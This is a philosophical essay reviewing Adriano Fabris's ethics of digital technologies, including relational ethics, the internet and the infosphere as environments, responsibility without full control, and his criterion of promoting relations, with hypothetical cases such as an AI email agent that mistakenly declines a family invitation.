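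Fabris could agree that relations matter most in ethics, but not that a relation determines what its members are, because on his view a relation requires members that already differ. He also has a practical reason to be cautious about basing standing on how people respond. A manufacturer could then raise a robot's standing by giving it large eyes and a warm voice, while a more capable machine in a plain metal box would get none. People have also often failed terribly to respond to other people, without reducing those people's standing.

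Fabris's distinction between full and relative autonomy leaves open a question raised by relational ethics about what people might owe a machine. Both kinds of autonomy concern what the machine can do as an agent, so they have little bearing on this question. A newborn baby doesn't set its own values, yet nobody concludes that it may be treated as a tool. Something else must distinguish the baby from the robot. The obvious candidate is the ability to feel pain, which neither kind of autonomy implies.

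## The internet, social networks and connected devices as environments

Fabris's third chapter moves from devices to the environments they open up. It begins with the idea that communication creates a common space, though Fabris admits in the 2021 talk that "space" is a metaphor. Networked devices keep this space open even when nobody is paying attention to it. Fossa reports that, for Fabris, online relations persist even when the people in them are not fully aware of them, and can be reactivated at any time. Fabris concludes that people don't just use this space but live in it, much as they live in natural surroundings.

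A café owner who has never opened a review site (not Fabris's example) may still lose customers because of what strangers write there. This supports Fabris's view of the internet as an environment, and he could perhaps go further, since a digital environment can include people who have never used it. But the comparison with nature is limited because, unlike the weather, a review site is controlled by a company, which can change overnight which reviews appear first.

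Fabris calls these environments virtual. The word comes from the Latin *virtus*, which means both virtue and the "capacity that is proper to something", a phrase Neri quotes. The virtual is therefore more than possible, because it has the power to become real. In *Los sentidos de lo virtual* (2009), Fabris argued that every possibility seems to stay open online, so choices there lack the "hard taste of renunciation" that real choices have. Fossa reports that Fabris also warns in the 2018 book that people may assume whatever technology makes possible is good, and may treat what happens online as reversible and unconnected with real life. A teenager who deletes a cruel comment, for example, can't undo its effect on a classmate who has already read it.

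As with the smartphone, Fabris's remedy is to be able to leave. This is good advice for people who chose to enter, but the café owner can't leave, because customers will keep reviewing her.

### Three stages of the internet

Fabris divides the history of the internet into three stages. In the first, "netsurfers" moved between websites. In the second, social networks made users the producers of what they shared. In the third, the Internet of Things, connected machines exchange data by themselves. Each stage added to the earlier ones, so the problems of all three are still current. In the 2020 essay, Fabris also mentions the internet protocols of 1982, which let computers exchange data over telephone lines, and the World Wide Web of 1989, which linked texts together.

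With the netsurfers' internet, Fabris is concerned about search engines, whose results only seem neutral. Fossa explains that a search engine has to select and order information, so it can't simply present it. Fabris wants users to understand how these tools work and to remember that the results are partial. But no order would be neutral. If someone searches for "back pain", the engine must put something first, whether the newest page, the most popular or the one a hospital wrote. The useful questions are which criteria the company chose and whether anyone outside can examine them. Users' awareness helps only a little here, because knowing that a list is partial doesn't tell them what is missing from it. (Fabris also discusses unequal access to the internet between countries and social groups, which he treats as a matter of justice.)

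Social networks change both communities and personal identity. In the 2019 article, Fabris argues that a platform, as the word suggests, flattens differences. Everyone has the same right to post, and users easily conclude that every opinion deserves the same weight, whatever its author knows about the subject. People then accept news because it matches what they already think, and each ends up in a "filter bubble" of information they agree with. Researchers disagree about how closed these bubbles are, but Fabris's distinction between sharing and participating doesn't depend on the answer. Participation requires people to argue for their opinions and choose the best, as in a democracy, whereas clicking "like" only registers a preference.

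According to Fabris, identity on a social network is fluid and fragile because users keep rebuilding it from photos, videos and comments that others must confirm. This fragility, he says, is why cyberbullying does so much damage, especially to the young. He also thinks users confuse expressing themselves with exposing themselves completely. In his view, someone who has shown everything will eventually have nothing left to say, and users need some privacy to remain different from one another, as his idea of relation requires.

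In the Internet of Things, devices exchange data to run systems such as home heating, electricity grids and automated transport. Neri quotes Fabris's questions about this data: "What should be done with all of this data? How can it be handled?" Fabris also asks whether it is legal to collect and store it. A heating system that records when a house is empty saves fuel, but a burglar could use the same record. Consent is harder to obtain than on a social network, where users at least click "I agree", because connected devices can also record people who haven't agreed to anything, such as a guest filmed by a doorbell. Fossa reports a further worry that people will stop feeling responsible for what such systems do, because the machines exchange data in a space where humans are absent.

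### Ethics of ICTs and ethics in ICTs

Fabris approaches these problems in two ways. "Ethics of ICTs" examines what the technologies do to people and society, and "ethics in ICTs" offers guidance on how to act when using them. He had made the same distinction in a 2015 handbook chapter, *Ethical Issues in Internet Communication*, where he called the two parts "Ethics of the Internet" and "Ethics in the Internet". The 2009 article already separates an ethics *of* the virtual from an ethics *in* the virtual, and cites a 2007 essay for a fuller treatment.

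In the case of search engines, ethics of the internet covers what happens to public knowledge when a few companies decide what people find first, while ethics in the internet covers questions such as whether a hotel may write its own reviews to climb the rankings. In the 2021 talk, Fabris says that ethics in ICTs ranges from simple online etiquette, through professional codes, to principles for anyone who deals with the technology.

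Fabris also compares ethics of ICTs to metaethics, the study of what moral language means and what moral claims rest on. He grants that the analogy is loose, but it is looser than he allows, because when he treats unequal access as an injustice, he is making an ordinary moral judgement about society. The difference between ethics of ICTs and ethics in ICTs seems to lie more in standpoint. La Civiltà Cattolica's reviewer describes ethics of the virtual as reflection from outside, offline, and ethics in the virtual as the criteria people follow once they are inside. The 2009 article adds that people can see even those criteria only from outside. This is one reason Fabris cares so much about being able to leave the virtual environment.

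People sometimes have to choose between environments, such as when deciding whether to answer a message during a funeral. Rules for good conduct within a group chat don't settle whether to open the chat at that moment. Fabris (2020), in *New Environments*, argues that ethics must now guide these choices as well, and that people will often need to give one environment priority over others.

### Fabris and Floridi on the infosphere

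Luciano Floridi is the philosopher best known for treating the internet as an environment. Fontevecchia (2026), introducing an interview with him in the Argentine newspaper *Perfil*, says that Floridi warned more than two decades ago that the internet was a place where people would live. Floridi calls this environment of information the "infosphere", by analogy with the biosphere. Fabris adopts the term and credits Floridi with reviving it, since other writers had used it for offline media in the early 1970s.

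Fabris adds that the infosphere is an "environment of environments" and consists of more than data. In his view, communication makes it a place to live by producing a surplus beyond the data, such as the common space between old friends on the phone. Floridi's information ethics holds that information itself deserves moral consideration. An essay in the journal Blesok similarly presents an ethics of the infosphere based on "respect for information". Fabris values the relations that people maintain by exchanging data. If two friends lost ten years of messages, he would presumably be concerned with how the loss affected their friendship.

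Fabris and Floridi also differ over the boundary between online and offline life. In the 2020 essay, Fabris objects to Floridi's term "onlife" on the grounds that people have come to think it good to adapt their offline lives to online standards. A couple who choose a restaurant because it will look good in photographs, and then hardly taste the food, would be a mild case. The objection to this attitude is reasonable, but Floridi's term doesn't require the attitude, since someone can observe that online and offline life have merged without thinking that the online side should set the standards.

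Fabris's use of "infosphere" also makes the boundary harder to defend. In the 2021 talk, he follows Floridi in describing the infosphere as an environment in which people live both offline and online. If so, offline life is already inside the infosphere, and people can't protect it just by keeping online and offline life separate, as he recommended in 2020. In the talk, he asks instead for a correct relation between environments and an order of priority among them. This position is better because the couple could let the restaurant's photographs guide their choice and still care more about the dinner.

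### Responsibility without control

The book ends with the claim that human beings are responsible for the effects of their devices and also for the environment in which they act, even if it does not depend on them and they lack full control over it (p. 120 of the Italian edition, quoted in La Civiltà Cattolica). The journal's reviewer explains that people, unlike machines, can knowingly decide to take charge of something they did not directly cause. Fossa adds that taking charge includes questioning the assumptions on which the environment rests.

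Personal AI agents, which can read and send email by themselves, make a good test, though neither Fabris nor his reviewers discuss them in this context. Suppose a woman lets an agent manage her inbox. It finds a wedding invitation from a brother she has not spoken to for years and politely declines in her name, even though she wanted to go.

Ordinary ideas of responsibility cover much of this. She is partly to blame if she ignored a warning about what the agent could send, and so are the designers if they let it answer personal messages without asking her. Fabris's claim makes a difference when everyone has taken reasonable care and the agent still sends the message. On his view, she should then do more than truthfully tell her brother that it wasn't her fault. She should put things right with him, find out what else the agent has sent, and consider whether it should handle family letters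 at all. She takes this on without admitting guilt, and the agent can't do it for her because it has only relative autonomy.

The claim implies that designers should be concerned with more than faults in their own product. Once agents write in people's names, everyone has some reason to wonder whether a message's named sender wrote it. No single company created this doubt or can remove it, but companies could agree to label messages that an agent wrote. Floridi's theory supports a similar conclusion for different reasons. Mather argues in *Information Ethics* that the theory adds another community to those towards which ICT professionals already have responsibilities.

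But the brother lives in this environment too, as do millions of others, and Fabris's wording applies to all of them. If everyone is responsible, each person can reasonably wait for someone else to act. The phrase "full control" suggests an answer, because people who lack full control may still have some, in very different amounts. The brother can ring his sister, she can change the agent's permissions, and the designers can change the default for every user. If responsibility grows with the power to change things, the claim does guide people, and the designers bear the most responsibility. Neither Fossa nor La Civiltà Cattolica reports such a scale in the book. Without one, a company could use the claim to tell its customers that they are responsible for the state of the internet.

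The 2019 article shows that Fabris would resist this. He calls it imprudent to accept a platform's terms unread, but partly excuses users because they can only accept or refuse them. He suggests that users who can't negotiate alone should seek general rules together, perhaps under a global authority, though he thinks effective action is still far off. Collective action suits his claim well, since many people who each have a little control may have a lot together.

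### The ethics of relation

People who take responsibility for an environment need a criterion for improving it. In the 2021 talk, Fabris states one as a command: act so as to promote ever new relations, and to widen and extend them, instead of blocking them.

Fabris derives his ethical criterion from the structure of action. Human beings and artificial agents now act in the same environments, so he looks for something their actions share and finds that to act is to put relations into effect. He then says that a good relation affirms itself as a relation, by which he means that it gives rise to others. For example, two neighbours who share a ladder may end up organising a street party. Good relations lead to new ones anyway, and under the criterion agents should bring this about deliberately.

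Coda, Gamberini and colleagues (2011) discuss an earlier form of this argument in *TeorEtica*, a round table on Fabris's book of the same name. In the theologian Paolo Gamberini's reconstruction, if to be is to be in relation and, as an old metaphysical principle holds, being and goodness coincide, then the good is relation. Another traditional principle holds that goodness spreads itself, so a good relation generates relations. Fabris compares his criterion to Kant's categorical imperative, which tests a rule of action by asking whether it could hold for everyone. Gamberini wonders whether such a test gives the good any content or only a form, and replies on Fabris's behalf that concrete involvement supplies the content. But involvement alone can't supply it, since people can be deeply involved in a feud.

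A feud also spreads, drawing in cousins and friends and creating new alliances, so the power to generate relations can't be what makes a relation good. In *Etica e relazione in Carmelo Vigna* (2017), Fabris had said that an ontology of relation is ethical in itself. In his 2021 replies to critics, he concedes that evil spreads itself too and that people must therefore choose. He now thinks the structure of reality gives them good reasons to act relationally but doesn't determine their choice. One reason he gives is that ignoring how things are connected leads to climatic, geopolitical and social emergencies.

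That reason appeals to consequences, yet in the talk Fabris finds consequentialist ethics inadequate for digital environments, along with virtue ethics and ethics based on human nature. He says these theories are hard to apply there because they are primarily about human action, but that he has no room to develop the point. The objection has some force against virtue ethics and natural law, since a search engine has no character to improve or human nature to fulfil. It is weak against utilitarianism, which can judge the effects on those affected whether a person or a program caused them. Fabris also does not give up virtue entirely, since in 2019 he recommends prudence to users of social networks.

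A social network designed to hold attention, which is again not a case Fabris discusses, poses a problem for the criterion. The network suggests strangers to follow, announces every reply and rewards users for inviting friends. It produces new contacts, and these produce more, so it easily meets the criterion as worded in 2021. Fabris would answer that contacts are not yet relations. In the 2019 article he says there is a limit beyond which a relation stops being one and a community becomes an undifferentiated mass. He also words the criterion differently there, as doing what promotes a relation and does not destroy it. This version is better because it covers the relations people already have, so a network fails it by leaving a user with 900 contacts and no time for her sister.

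Fabris says that the criterion allows people to exclude actions that don't conform to it and, if necessary, to block them. This covers blocking a harasser, even though doing so can look like a breach of the criterion. A man who sends a woman abuse whenever she posts may drive her out of a group where she has many friends, so blocking him keeps more relations open than it closes. The conclusion that she may block him is right, but this reason for it is indirect. She would be just as entitled to block him if she had no friends in the group and nothing else to lose, because he is hurting her and she doesn't want to hear from him.

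The review in La Civiltà Cattolica deals with both cases more easily. The reviewer agrees that people should favour wider and more fruitful relationships, but bases this ideal on "the relational structure of the person" and adds that people should not treat others as instruments or threaten their freedom and dignity. A reader can then object that the attention-holding network uses its members' friendships to keep them on the site, and that the harasser ignores a woman's refusal, without having to count relations in either case.

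Fabris's own work supports this reading. In the 2017 article on Vigna, an Italian philosopher in the Catholic tradition, Fabris places himself within a different strand of Christian philosophy and says that moral philosophy should start from an inquiry into the human person. The 2021 talk starts elsewhere because Fabris wants one principle for human and artificial action. He says that the same structure connects human beings with one another, artificial entities with one another, and human beings with artificial entities.

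If the wider basis makes relations between machines count in the same way as relations between people, a thermostat that begins exchanging data with a fridge has done some good, even if nobody benefits. Fabris surely doesn't believe this, given his worries about connected devices. A person-based ethics can still judge machines' actions by how they affect people. It also fits better with the end of the 2018 book, where Fabris holds that only human beings can take responsibility for the environment they share with machines.
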